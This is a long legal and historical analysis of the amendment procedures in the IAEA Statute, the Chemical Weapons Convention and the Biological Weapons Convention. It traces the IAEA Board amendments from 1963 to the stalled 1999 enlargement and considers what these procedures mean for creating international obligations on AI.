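# Amending the IAEA Statute, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention: Rules, Record and What They Mean for AI Obligations

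## The three treaties and their amendment rules

States use three treaties to try to keep nuclear, biological and chemical technology away from weapons: the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Most states belong to all three. Proposals for international obligations on artificial intelligence often cite them as models to copy or as existing instruments that states could extend to cover AI. To extend a treaty in the full legal sense, its parties have to amend it by changing its text through the procedure the treaty sets out.

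The three treaties' amendment procedures have little in common. Two-thirds of the IAEA's members can bind the rest to an amendment. A single party can block a CWC amendment by voting against it. A BWC amendment binds only the states that accept it.

### What the treaties require and who belongs

The IAEA Statute is the treaty that founded the agency. According to the IAEA's *Statute* page, a conference at United Nations headquarters approved the text on 23 October 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957. Article II of the treaty text, IAEA (1956), tells the agency to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that no help it gives serves a military purpose. Article XII gives IAEA inspectors wide rights of access, but only for the agency's own projects and for arrangements where the parties ask for safeguards, the accounting and inspection measures that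 check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Joining the IAEA therefore does not open a state's reactors to inspection, which requires a separate safeguards agreement.

The agency has 181 members, or 182 if Timor-Leste is included. The General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, approved Timor-Leste's application on 14 September 2026. *国际原子能机构批准东帝汶入会申请* (2026), from the Chinese news site 华声在线, reported that the country still had to deposit its instrument of acceptance before it became a member. allAfrica's *Southern Africa*, a report on Angola's election to the agency's Board at the same conference, already gives the total as 182. The calculations below use 181 and include the result for 182 where the difference matters.

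The BWC came into force on 26 March 1975. Its parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins for hostile use, or the weapons to deliver them, and must prohibit the same things on their own territory. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) counts 189 States Parties. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified the convention, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither.

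The BWC's fifteen articles are together barely half as long as one article of the CWC, according to a January 2021 legal note by the international lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons*. Much of what the BWC omits is verification, and no organisation carries out inspections under it. A party that suspects another of a breach can consult it and, if that fails, complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. The convention's own staff is a small Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, which gives the parties administrative support.

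The CWC, in force since 29 April 1997, demands much more of its parties. They may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. The treaty also set up an inspecting body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). According to the OPCW's summary of the articles, every party must submit declarations within 30 days of the treaty entering into force for it, and Article VI extends verification to activities the convention does not prohibit, which in practice means the ordinary chemical industry. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* puts the number of States Parties at 193. Israel signed but never ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have neither signed nor acceded.

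### The general-purpose criterion

Both weapons bans define what they forbid by purpose, type and quantity rather than by a closed list of substances. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. Article I of the BWC covers biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful ends, which Tuzmukhamedov calls a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion. Under Article II of the CWC, any toxic chemical, or precursor to one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose the convention permits and keeps it in types and amounts that fit that purpose.

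Chlorine is the usual example. A waterworks may store tonnes of it, but the same gas in a cylinder that a helicopter drops on a town is a chemical weapon. This is so even though chlorine appears in none of the CWC's schedules, the three lists of chemicals that parties must declare and open to inspection, because the ban also covers chemicals that are not listed. Quantity matters too. A laboratory can easily explain having a few milligrams of a toxin for testing antidotes, but probably not several kilograms.

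Because the criterion is based on purpose, the bans cover new agents and methods without amendment. The BWC's drafters in 1971 could not have built a virus from its genetic sequence, but the words "whatever their origin or method of production" cover a virus built that way, as well as one designed with the help of an AI model. A state that wants to outlaw AI-designed pathogens or nerve agents therefore needs no amendment. However, the criterion applies only to agents, chemicals and the equipment for using them as weapons. A general-purpose AI model is none of these, so a duty to test such models, register them or open them to inspectors would be new law.

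The IAEA Statute has no equivalent. Its Article XX names the materials that concern the agency (plutonium-239, uranium-233, enriched uranium and so on) and lets the 35-member Board of Governors add others over time.

### From proposal to binding law

An amendment normally passes through four stages. First, a state proposes a text. States then settle the text by a vote, called approval or adoption, which does not yet bind anyone. The third stage is acceptance, or ratification, in which an individual state formally consents after completing its own domestic procedure, often including a vote in parliament. The state consents by depositing a signed instrument with the depositary, the government or official who keeps the record. The depositary is the United States for the IAEA Statute and the UN Secretary-General for the CWC, while Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States share the role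 for the BWC. Finally, the amendment enters into force once the depositary has received the acceptances the treaty requires.

Delegates can approve an amendment in one conference session, but it can then wait decades for acceptance, because ministries and legislatures in dozens of countries must find time for a measure that few of their voters have heard of. The IAEA lists two amendments, one on the make-up of its Board and one on its budget cycle, that the General Conference approved in 1999 and that are still not in force.

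### The IAEA: two-thirds of the votes, then two-thirds of the members

Article XVIII of the IAEA Statute lets any member propose an amendment. The Director General sends certified copies of the proposal to all members at least ninety days before the General Conference considers it. The Board of Governors submits observations, which the Conference must consider before it votes, but the Board cannot veto the amendment. Article XVIII sets no deadline for the Board's observations, which leaves some room for delay.

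Approval takes two-thirds of the members present and voting. Every member has one vote, with no weighting for nuclear powers or large contributors. A quorum is a majority of members, or 91 of the 181. If exactly 91 attended and all of them voted, 61 votes in favour would approve an amendment, whereas acceptance takes roughly twice as many states. Abstentions would lower the number needed for approval, since they do not ordinarily count as votes. Real sessions draw far more delegations than the quorum requires.

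Two-thirds of all members must accept an amendment by depositing instruments of acceptance. With 181 members, that is 121 states, rounded up. With Timor-Leste as the 182nd member, it is 122. The agency calculates this threshold from its current membership, not its membership on the day of the vote. The IAEA's *List of Member States* showed 180 members in November 2024, and the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025), a report by the Director General on one of the 1999 amendments, put the threshold at 120. The threshold therefore rises by two for every three states that join.

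A government that never acts on an amendment has the same effect on the count as one that objects to it, and 61 such governments are enough to keep the amendment out of force. A member that has lost its vote in the General Conference over unpaid contributions still counts in the total of which two-thirds must accept. Article XVIII sets no deadline for acceptance, so an amendment that falls short stays open.

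Once the 121st instrument arrives, the amendment comes into force for all members, including as many as 60 that never accepted it. A member that is unwilling to accept an amendment may withdraw from the agency by written notice to the United States as depositary. For the Statute's first five years, only such members could withdraw. The same paragraph has let any member withdraw at any time since July 1962, when those five years ended, so dissenting members no longer have a special right to leave.

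A state that withdraws from the IAEA loses its vote and its claim to technical help, but it still owes its budget contribution for the year and remains bound by its contracts for agency projects. It may also remain subject to inspection. When North Korea left in 1994, during a quarrel over access to its nuclear sites, the agency maintained that the country's safeguards agreement was still in force.

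Article XVIII also allows a general review of the Statute if a simple majority of those voting approves it. Any amendment resulting from the review would have to meet both two-thirds requirements.

### The CWC: no negative votes, and every yes vote a promise to ratify

Article XV of the CWC allows any party to propose an amendment by sending it to the Director-General of the OPCW, who circulates it. The proposal goes forward only if at least one-third of the parties notify the Director-General within 30 days of circulation that they support further consideration. With 193 parties, that means 65 states. Giving notice does not commit a state to supporting the amendment itself, but a month is very little time to get notices from 65 foreign ministries.

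If enough states parties ask for it, the OPCW convenes an Amendment Conference, the only body that may consider the proposal. The conference takes place immediately after a regular session of the parties' annual conference, unless the states that requested it want an earlier date. It must take place at least 60 days after the proposal was circulated.

Adoption requires positive votes from a majority of all States Parties, which is 97 of 193, and no negative votes. Absent parties count toward the total, so 97 must vote in favour however many attend. An amendment can therefore be adopted with 96 parties abstaining or absent, but one negative vote defeats it even if the other 192 parties vote in favour.

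The amendment then enters into force for all 193 parties 30 days after every state that voted for it has ratified. Adoption requires 97 yes votes, and each additional yes vote adds another government that can hold up the amendment by failing to ratify. Administrative and technical changes to the CWC's annexes follow a quicker procedure that needs no ratification.

Suppose each state that votes yes on a CWC amendment has a 99 per cent chance of ratifying it within ten years, independently of the others. The probability that all of them ratify in that time is about 38 per cent with 97 yes votes (0.99 to the power of 97) and about 14 per cent with a unanimous 193. The 99 per cent figure is a generous guess, and independence is unrealistic because governments copy and press each other, but the direction of the result does not depend on either assumption. Under the IAEA's rule, the same 99 per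 cent would make success practically certain, because an amendment can take effect even if 60 states have not ratified it, whereas the CWC requires ratification by every state that voted yes.

States that abstain are bound by an amendment without ratifying it, which creates some odd incentives. A government that favours an amendment but doubts that its parliament will ever ratify it helps most by abstaining. A government that dislikes the amendment but would rather not be seen casting the only negative vote can vote yes and then never ratify, which blocks the amendment just as surely and much less visibly. Abstention is the worst choice for an opponent, because it gives up the veto and exposes the state to an obligation that its legislature never examined. Where a constitution requires parliamentary consent for new treaty duties, a cautious legal adviser might well recommend voting no for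 that reason alone.

The CWC gives parties no specific right to withdraw over an amendment. A party that objects to one can leave only under the general withdrawal clause in Article XVI, which requires it to give 90 days' notice and to decide that extraordinary events have jeopardised the country's supreme interests.

### The BWC: a majority, but only for the willing

Article XI of the BWC is only a couple of sentences long. According to a paraphrase by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, any party may propose an amendment, which enters into force for the states that have accepted it once a majority of parties have done so. Each later state is bound from the day it accepts. With 189 parties, a majority is 95. NTI's status box shows 190 parties, which would raise the majority to 96, but its log of accessions lists 189, as does the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs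 (UNODA).

Article XI of the Biological Weapons Convention sets out no procedure for approving the text of an amendment. It contains no notice period, no vote and, as Tuzmukhamedov points out, no forum in which parties could negotiate a proposal. The wording must nevertheless be settled before the required majority of 95 states can accept it. The natural place to do that is the Review Conference, where parties examine how the convention is working, usually every five years. Review Conferences decide by consensus, so using one would in practice give every delegation a veto over the text, even though the treaty formally requires only a majority. The parties could instead call a special conference with its own voting rule, but they would first have to agree on that rule.

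If an amendment reached 95 acceptances, the BWC would have 95 parties under the amended text and 94 under the 1972 text alone. Only the 1972 text would apply between a state in one group and a state in the other. The 189 parties form 17,766 pairs, and both states would have accepted the amendment in 4,465 of them. The amendment would therefore govern about a quarter of the relationships under the treaty when it entered into force. This fraction should not be taken too literally, because a weapons ban is more than a set of two-way promises, but it does show how limited the reach of an amendment accepted by a bare majority would be.

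How much that matters depends on the amendment. A clarification might do little harm even if half the parties ignored it. Refusals matter more for an inspection system, because the states that inspectors would most want to visit can stay among the 94 indefinitely without legal penalty. Under Article XI, a state can refuse an amendment without leaving the treaty or blocking the amendment for others.

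### The rules side by side

The figures in this table assume 181 IAEA members, 193 CWC parties and 189 BWC parties.

| | IAEA Statute, Article XVIII | CWC, Article XV | BWC, Article XI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose | Any member | Any party | Any party |
| Before the vote | 90 days' notice; observations from the Board | 65 parties must support consideration within 30 days | No procedure |
| Approval | Two-thirds of those present and voting in the General Conference | 97 votes in favour and none against, in an Amendment Conference | No vote and no named forum |
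| Acceptance | 121 members | Every party that voted yes (97 to 193) | 95 parties |
| Fewest states that can prevent entry into force after approval | 61 | 1, if it voted yes | 95 |
| Whom the amendment binds | All members | All parties | Only those that accept |
| Way out for a dissenter | Withdrawal from the agency by written notice | A negative vote beforehand; general withdrawal clause afterwards | Not accepting |

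### The default law of treaties

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969 and in force since 1980, supplies general rules for treaties that lack their own. It does not formally apply to the IAEA Statute or the BWC, which both predate 1980, and the United States has never ratified it. But its rules on interpretation count as customary law, and governments and courts routinely apply them to older treaties.

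Article 39 of the Vienna Convention allows parties to amend a treaty by agreement. Article 40 sets the procedure for treaties with many parties, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Every party must receive notice of a proposed amendment and may take part in deciding how to respond and in negotiating the result. The amended text binds only the states that accept it. A state that joins the treaty later becomes a party to the amended version unless it declares otherwise, but the old version governs its relations with parties that never accepted the amendment.

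Of the three treaties, the BWC is closest to the default in Article 40. Its Article XI adds a majority threshold, and Article 40 is a sensible guide to what Article XI leaves out, such as who must be notified of a proposal and who may take part in negotiating it. The IAEA and CWC rules are exceptions because both can bind a state that never accepted the amendment, as states agreed when they joined.

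Article 41 lets two or more parties modify a treaty among themselves if the treaty does not prohibit the change, the other parties keep their rights and take on no extra burden, and the change does not undermine the purpose of the treaty as a whole. They must also notify the other parties. Forty BWC parties that wanted to inspect one another's laboratories could use this route without the permission of the remaining 149. Article 41 cannot be used to change anything that must be the same for every party. For example, a group of IAEA members could not use it to enlarge the Board of Governors, because all members share one Board.

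Parties can also change what a treaty requires without amending its text. Under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must take into account later agreements between the parties about a treaty's meaning, as well as later practice that establishes such an agreement. Article I of the BWC, for example, bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring and retaining biological weapons, but does not list their use. The 1996 Review Conference declared, without needing ratification by any parliament, that use nevertheless violates the article, and, as Tuzmukhamedov records, later conferences reaffirmed this.

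This approach has two limits. First, the parties themselves must agree. In 2014, in a case about Japanese whaling, the International Court of Justice refused to treat resolutions of the International Whaling Commission as a later agreement on the whaling treaty's meaning, because some parties, including Japan, had not supported them. A majority vote over objections may carry weight inside an organisation, but it does not meet the test of Article 31(3). Second, the agreement must interpret the treaty. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and studies such rules, concluded in 2018 that parties who agree on a reading are presumed to be interpreting their treaty, not amending it. The 1996 declaration easily qualifies as an interpretation, because a state can hardly use a weapon without first acquiring it. Nothing in the same article's wording would support a declaration that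 it obliges states to license AI developers.

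## The three IAEA amendments that took effect, 1963 to 1989

The IAEA Statute is the only one of the three treaties that states have amended. The amendments took effect in 1963, 1973 and 1989, and all three concern Article VI, which determines who sits on the Board of Governors.

Under Article VI, the outgoing Board designates some members of the new Board, mainly for being the most advanced in nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the others by region. The designated seats usually go to the same countries year after year, while the elected members rotate. In 1956, Israel complained in its comments on the draft Statute that no other major organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method". Noah Mayhew, a researcher at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, cites the remark from the agency's archives in *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), which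 traces seventy years of bargaining over Article VI.

### Two more elected seats, 1961 to 1963

The first Board had 23 members, 13 designated and 10 elected. Seven of the elected seats were reserved for particular regions and three were open to any region. Africa and the Middle East, which the Statute treated as one region, had one reserved seat. According to South Africa's delegate, the states that drafted the Statute had informally agreed that the region would also get one of the three open seats. At the first election, in 1957, Egypt won the reserved seat, but Morocco stood for an open seat and lost.

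In 1960 the General Conference asked the Board to draft an amendment. South Africa proposed two more elected seats. Argentina feared that Latin America would lose out and proposed two more designated seats instead, one for each region. Iraq and Mexico then rewrote the South African text to guarantee three elected seats to Latin America and three to Africa and the Middle East. Only Argentina told the Board that it would vote against this version. The Soviet Union wanted to divide the Board's seats equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries, but never made a formal proposal.

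The General Conference approved the Iraqi-Mexican text by acclamation on 4 October 1961. The amendment raised the number of elected members from ten to twelve and the size of the Board to 25.

At the same session, the Conference again failed to elect an African country to the Board. As a stopgap, the Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part without a vote, which some governors called "second-class membership". The two countries took up the invitation in September 1962, after another election had left Africa without an elected seat.

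Finland accepted the amendment within four weeks. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Amendment to the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1963) lists the acceptances by date. Spain's was the 53rd, on 31 January 1963, and the amendment came into force that day. Mayhew dates the entry into force to 20 February 1963, when the agency issued its circular about the amendment. If 53 acceptances were just enough, the agency had 79 members. By September 1963, Congo, Morocco and Iran held the region's three elected seats.

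### A larger Board, 1970 to 1973

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, required every party without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on its nuclear material. This would greatly expand the agency's work, and it gave these states more reason to care who ran the agency. That autumn a conference of states without nuclear weapons called for a more representative Board, and the General Conference asked the Board to review Article VI.

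By February 1970 a committee of the whole Board had eight rival proposals to consider in the review. Pakistan wanted to reserve permanent seats for the nuclear-weapon states. Belgium wanted to allocate seats by installed nuclear power and fuel-cycle activity. The Soviet Union preferred a smaller Board than the one in the Western-backed text, and warned that upsetting the political balance of 1956 might discourage states from joining the NPT. In July the Board, unable to agree, sent five proposals to the General Conference without recommending any of them, as the Statute allows.

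The Conference approved the Western-backed text by 54 votes to nine, with 13 abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so 42 votes would have been enough. The amendment increased the Board from 25 members to 34, of whom 12 were designated and 22 elected. It abolished a separate category of designated seats for producers of uranium and suppliers of technical assistance, made Africa its own region and combined the Middle East with South Asia.

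The amendment came into force on 1 June 1973, about 32 months after the vote. An Egyptian delegate later put that year's membership at 103, which would have required 69 acceptances. These figures are approximate, because the same delegate gave 75 members for 1963, fewer than the list of acceptances implies. Even so, the 54 states that voted yes were too few to bring the amendment into force, and about 15 more acceptances had to come from states that had abstained, voted against it, missed the vote or joined later.

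Once in force, the amendment applied to its opponents as well. Czechoslovakia, Hungary and the Soviet Union had argued for the rival Soviet text, and all three sat on the Board that took office under the new rules in September 1973.

### "Nine" becomes "ten", 1984 to 1989

The third amendment only changed "nine" to "ten", in the two places where the word occurred, according to the draft resolution printed in the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.1 of the Statute* (1984). Since 1973 the outgoing Board had designated "the nine members most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced member from any region in which none of the nine was located.

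China was the reason for the amendment, although the text does not mention it. The People's Republic had just joined the agency, and its nuclear programme was advanced enough to claim a designated seat. Japan already held the one for the Far East, and there were only nine seats for the most advanced members, so China could have taken one only if another country lost it. The amendment avoided this by adding a tenth. When President Reagan asked the US Senate for its consent in June 1985, he said the enlargement would accommodate China's entry.

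Twenty-one states sponsored the draft, including China, the United States and the Soviet Union. The Board recommended it unanimously on 6 June 1984, without any discussion according to Tunisia's delegate, and the General Conference approved it on 27 September. The speed annoyed African and Asian members, who had by then spent seven years asking for more elected seats. In the Board debate recorded in the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.2 of the Statute* (1984), Zaire's delegate observed that the Board had settled China's seat in less than a year. The day after approving that seat, the General Conference again sent the question of the elected seats back to the Board.

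China has sat on the Board since 1984, before the amendment that created its seat had the acceptances it needed. Belgium's delegate told the Board in June that China would take its seat at the end of the September session, thanks to "a liberal interpretation of the Statute". The agency's circular *Amendment of Article VI.A.1 of the Statute* (1990) gives 28 December 1989 as the date the amendment took effect. Jamaica deposited its acceptance that day.

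### Why each amendment took longer

| | First amendment | Second amendment | Third amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the Board | 23 to 25 members | 25 to 34 members | 34 to 35 members |
| Approval | 4 October 1961, by acclamation | 1970, by 54 votes to 9 with 13 abstentions | 27 September 1984, on the Board's unanimous recommendation |
| Acceptances needed | 53 | About 69 | 75 or 76 |
| In force | 31 January 1963 | 1 June 1973 | 28 December 1989 |
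| Delay | About 16 months | About 32 months | About 63 months |

The delay roughly doubled each time, but three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the pattern did not last. Another doubling would have brought the two 1999 amendments into force around 2010, but neither is in force yet.

Members accepted the third amendment more slowly than the first, and growth in membership explains little of the delay. A larger membership raises the number of acceptances needed, but also the number of states that can supply them, so two-thirds of 112 members would take no longer than two-thirds of 79 if members accepted at the same pace. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Amendments to Article VI, paragraph A, sub 1 of the Statute*, gives dates for 75 acceptances of the third amendment. (East Germany, one of the sponsors, is missing from the list and may have been a 76th.) Sixteen months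 after its approval, the first amendment was already in force, whereas the third had only 29 acceptances at that stage. The third amendment's 53rd acceptance, which would have been enough in 1963, came almost 39 months after approval.

Newer members being slower than the founders may not fully explain the slowdown. The two lists allow a partial check, because forty of the states that had accepted the first amendment by January 1963 also accepted the third. Their median time from approval to acceptance rose from about nine months to about fourteen, with thirty-two states slower the second time and eight faster. Some slowing was to be expected in a group picked for having been quick in the 1960s, but the comparison also leaves out states that accepted the first amendment and are absent from the later list. One of these is Spain, whose acceptance completed the required two-thirds in 1963 but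 which objected in 1984 that the procedure for seating China ignored the claims of countries like itself.

Half of the 40 states accepted the third amendment within 11 months, and the rest took between 16 and 55 months. If domestic procedures had become slower everywhere, far fewer states should have accepted that quickly. Britain took just over two months in both the 1960s and the 1980s, and France and the Soviet Union were quicker in the 1980s.

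The United States took 48 months to accept the third amendment, compared with six for the first, which shows that an amendment can stall without any opposition. Reagan sent the third amendment to the Senate nine months after its approval. The Senate consented more than three years later, on 7 September 1988, by 97 votes to none, according to *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 732* in Voteview, a database of congressional votes. The United States deposited its acceptance nine days after that. The Constitution's rules on treaties were the same as in 1962, so most of the extra time was probably spent waiting for the Senate to act.

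American law also makes delaying an amendment safer than rejecting it. Under the US Code's *Termination of authority and participation in Agency* (2019), most of the legal authority for American participation in the agency lapses if the Senate formally rejects an amendment that the agency has adopted, but not while the amendment is pending.

The remaining explanation is a lack of pressure, and it fits the evidence best. In 1962 African states needed the first amendment in force before they could count on a vote on the Board. Tunisia accepted it in under three months and Ghana in just over five. Both took more than 54 months to accept the third amendment, from which they gained nothing. The Director General also kept attention on the first amendment by circulating a running list of acceptances, which had 12 states at the end of April 1962 and 38 in its sixth revision that September. Twenty-two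 states accepted in the eleven weeks to 27 September, around the time of that year's General Conference.

Nobody was waiting for the third amendment in the same way, because China already had its seat. Its sponsors still accepted it much faster than other members did. Within 16 months, 14 of the 21 sponsors had accepted, compared with 15 of the other ninety or so members. But among the sponsors, West Germany took 31 months, Nigeria almost 34 and the United States 48. The only declarations and objections on the Dutch list concern West Berlin. West Germany extended the amendment to the city, and the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia protested.

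The second amendment fits this account less well. Seats were at stake, as in 1961, yet acceptance took twice as long. The divided vote may be part of the reason, since the amendment needed acceptances from states that had not voted for it. But a divided vote cannot be the main cause of delay in general, because the third amendment had no recorded opposition and took the longest.

None of the three amendments changed what the agency does or what its members owe it. They left safeguards, inspection rights and the list of nuclear materials unchanged. Accepting one did not require a government to regulate its industry or admit inspectors. Even the smallest amendment, which added one Board seat for a country that already occupied it, took more than five years to enter into force.

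### The general review

Article XVIII.B put the question of a general review of the Statute on the agenda of the fifth annual General Conference after the Statute came into force. That session met in 1961 and approved the first amendment.

No amendment has come out of a general review. The IAEA attributes all three changes to paragraphs A and C of Article XVIII, the ordinary route by which a member proposes a specific text. Members can still propose a general review, because paragraph B allows it at later sessions too. In the 1980s Spain, Italy and others asked to reconsider "Article VI as a whole", a much smaller task, but members could not agree on that either.

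## The 1999 amendment to enlarge the IAEA Board

IAEA members could not agree on a new Article VI in the 1980s and spent the next decade negotiating a narrower agreement on the size of the Board. On 1 October 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment that would enlarge the Board from 35 members to 43. Mayhew records that the President of the Conference told delegates they had resolved a long-standing problem. Like the budget amendment approved at the same session, the enlargement has still not come into force. In September 2026 the Conference elected eleven countries to a Board that still has 35 members, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих* (2026).

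### Forty-three seats and a list

The Board now has 35 members. The outgoing Board designates 13, ten of them as the most advanced in nuclear technology in the world, and the General Conference elects the other 22. In 2025, Laura Rockwood of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation reminded delegates that the number 35 is not in the Statute (VCDNP, 2025). It comes from adding up the Statute's provisions and from practice.

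The amendment drops the worldwide category. Under the resolution, which the IAEA published that October, each of the eight areas would have a fixed number of designated seats, ranging from one for South East Asia and the Pacific to four for Western Europe. There would be 18 designated seats in all. The number of elected seats would rise to 25, of which 22 would belong to particular areas. Western Europe, Eastern Europe, and the Middle East and South Asia would share two more, and Latin America and Eastern Europe would share the last.

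In September 1999 the Board used statistical tables that counted a shared seat as a half or a third of a seat for each area sharing it. The figures below come from those tables, in the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1999).

| Area | Members in 1999 | Seats now | Seats under the amendment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Latin America | 20 | 6 | 6½ | ½ |
| Western Europe | 24 | 8 | 8⅔ | ⅔ |
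| Eastern Europe | 21 | 4 | 6⅙ | 2⅙ |
| Africa | 28 | 5⅓ | 7 | 1⅔ |
| Middle East and South Asia | 18 | 3⅔ | 5⅔ | 2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 8 | 2⅔ | 3 | ⅓ |
| Far East | 7 | 3⅓ | 4 | ⅔ |
| Total | 128 | 35 | 43 | 8 |

No area would lose seats, and almost six of the eight new ones would go to Eastern Europe, Africa, and the Middle East and South Asia.

This will take more than acceptance by two-thirds of members, because the resolution also adds a paragraph K to Article VI, which requires a list placing every member of the agency in one of the eight areas. The Board must adopt the list and the General Conference must confirm it, each by 90 per cent of those present and voting. In a leaflet from its legal office, the IAEA therefore calls acceptance by two-thirds of members "a first step".

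If all 35 governors vote, 32 must vote yes, so four negative votes defeat the list. If six or more governors abstain or are absent, three are enough to defeat it. Approving an amendment to the Statute takes only two-thirds of the votes in the Conference, a lower threshold than the one for this list. The list must also cover every member, so a dispute over where one country belongs can hold up the whole amendment.

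Changing the list later would be even harder, because it would require a consensus within every area the change affects, followed by the same two votes. Admitting a new member to the agency would presumably count as a change, since the new member would need a place on the list.

### The bargain of 1997 to 1999

Spain proposed a Board of 44 members in 1985, and Italy did the same in 1986. The United States responded with a paper arguing that a larger Board would make consensus harder to reach, give the chair more governments to consult, and make meetings cost more. A working group then tried dividing the seats by six measures, including population, nuclear power, uranium production and budget contributions. According to Mayhew, the group concluded that looking for a single measure was futile.

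In April 1997 the Board's Chairman proposed to settle three disputes together: how many seats the Board should have, how to judge which countries were "most advanced", and which area each member belonged to. Canada tabled the part on seats, which would have produced a Board of 41, along with a list of members by area. Sudan, on behalf of the African Group, and Morocco each tabled a rival text. The General Conference welcomed all three texts without choosing any of them.

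Japan's 1998 proposal kept the figure of 41 but postponed the list. Governments could start ratifying at once, but the new seats would take effect only after two-thirds of the Board and two-thirds of the Conference had agreed on the list. After that, nobody could move a country to another area without its consent.

The list was difficult mainly because of Israel, which the Middle East and South Asia group has never admitted. In July 1998, Kuwait wrote on behalf of the Arab members that they could accept any solution that did not put Israel in that area before a comprehensive peace. They also wanted seven new seats instead of six. The Conference sent the question back to the Board again.

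The following May the Board's new Chairman, Miroslav Gregoric of Slovenia, suggested raising the majority for the list from two-thirds to 90 per cent and dropping the rule about a country's consent. He explained in a note to his draft that four votes in the Board, or about ten in the Conference, would be able to block the list. His proposal and the replies are in the Board's report on the final year of talks, *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (IAEA, 1999).

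The Arab ambassadors called the revision the best proposal so far, though two of them expressed reservations. Egypt wrote in support on behalf of the African Group, which wanted at least seven new seats. Israel said that it could accept the revision but preferred the Japanese text, presumably because the revision would end its veto over being moved. India, for the Middle East and South Asia group, asked for eight seats and wanted the affected areas to agree by consensus on the original list as well as on later changes. Iraq wanted unanimity. Syria objected that the 90 per cent figure had no parallel in other treaties and would set a precedent, and asked for two-thirds of all members instead. Cuba, for Latin America, would accept any text on the areas that everyone else could accept.

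In June Slovenia formally proposed the 90 per cent rule, adding a requirement of consensus within an affected area. Mayhew reads the change as giving the Arab Group the safeguards it had asked for a year earlier. But Israel's supporters could also expect to find four votes in the Board against a list they disliked, which probably explains why both sides could accept the rule. The question of Israel remained unresolved, and in September India's group was still asking for an assurance that Israel would join the group only after a successful peace process.

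The number of new seats was still unsettled when the Board debated the issue on 24 September 1999. Speaking for the European Union, Finland said it had originally wanted no expansion but would now accept up to six seats, or more only under very specific conditions. The United States would consider a concrete proposal with eight new seats but would not accept eight as an abstract principle. Russia said it had problems with parts of the package but did not elaborate.

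By the end of that debate, four draft resolutions all provided for a Board of 43, and the remaining dispute was over the shared seats. Eastern Europe and Latin America each claimed a third of one of them. South Africa's delegate said it would be a pity to get stuck over one-sixth of a seat, and Australia's delegate replied that no group was offering to give up its sixth. Morocco's draft avoided the dispute by creating a seat for Eastern Europe and Latin America alone. The Latin American group would not let the Board endorse this draft, so the Board sent all four to the General Conference and made no recommendation on size. A week later the Conference adopted Morocco's draft.

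The Board approved a checklist for choosing the designated members, with items ranging from power reactors and enrichment capacity to research papers and radioisotopes. The checklist is only a guideline and applies only once the amendment is in force. Two of its headings, a country's financial contributions to the agency and its record on non-proliferation, still had question marks next to them.

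### Seventy acceptances

Malta was the first to accept the amendment, on 30 December 1999. There were 25 acceptances by the end of 2001 and 41 by the end of 2004. The next 21 took more than fourteen years, ending with Kazakhstan's in February 2019. No member accepted in 2015, 2016 or 2017. In the Director General's report to the Conference for July 2021, the count was still 62, the same as two years earlier.

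Eight more states have followed: Belgium in 2022, Uzbekistan and Namibia in 2023, Burkina Faso and Turkmenistan in 2024, Honduras and Niger in 2025, and Senegal on 8 April 2026. That makes 70, according to *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Senegal was still the latest entry in the database's log of changes at the start of June 2026.

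The total may be one too low. According to IAEA's *Record of the Tenth Meeting* (2024), Tajikistan's delegate told the General Conference in September 2024 that her country had recently submitted its instrument to the United States, but Tajikistan is on neither the Dutch list nor the agency's list of June 2025. At the same meeting, Turkmenistan said it had deposited its instrument in August, and both lists date that acceptance to 21 October. A paperwork problem is the most likely explanation for Tajikistan's absence, although two years is a long time for such a problem to remain uncorrected.

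The target number of acceptances has also changed. In 1999, two-thirds of the 128 members in the Board's statistics would have been 86. The table below compares the official target with the number of acceptances at the time. The figure of 47 for 2007 comes from counting the dates of deposit.

| Date | Acceptances | Needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | 47 | 96 | 49 |
| July 2021 | 62 | 116 | 54 |
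| July 2025 | 68 | 120 | 52 |
| 2026 | 70 | 121 | 51 |

Twenty-three governments have accepted the amendment since August 2007, but it is now two acceptances further from its target than it was then. The shortfall will return to 52 acceptances once Timor-Leste completes its accession.

Since the report of July 2021, members have accepted the amendment at a rate of about one and a half a year. At that pace, the remaining 51 acceptances would take some 33 years, until about 2060, if no other country joined the agency. New members would raise the target. If every UN member joined, along with the Holy See and Palestine, the agency would have 195 members and a target of 130, which the present pace would reach in about 39 years. The shortfall has closed by only three in the past five years, and extending that rate would give roughly ninety years, but the agency will run out of states to admit long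 before then. The plausible range on this arithmetic is therefore 2060 to 2066, after which the Board and the Conference would still have to agree on the list.

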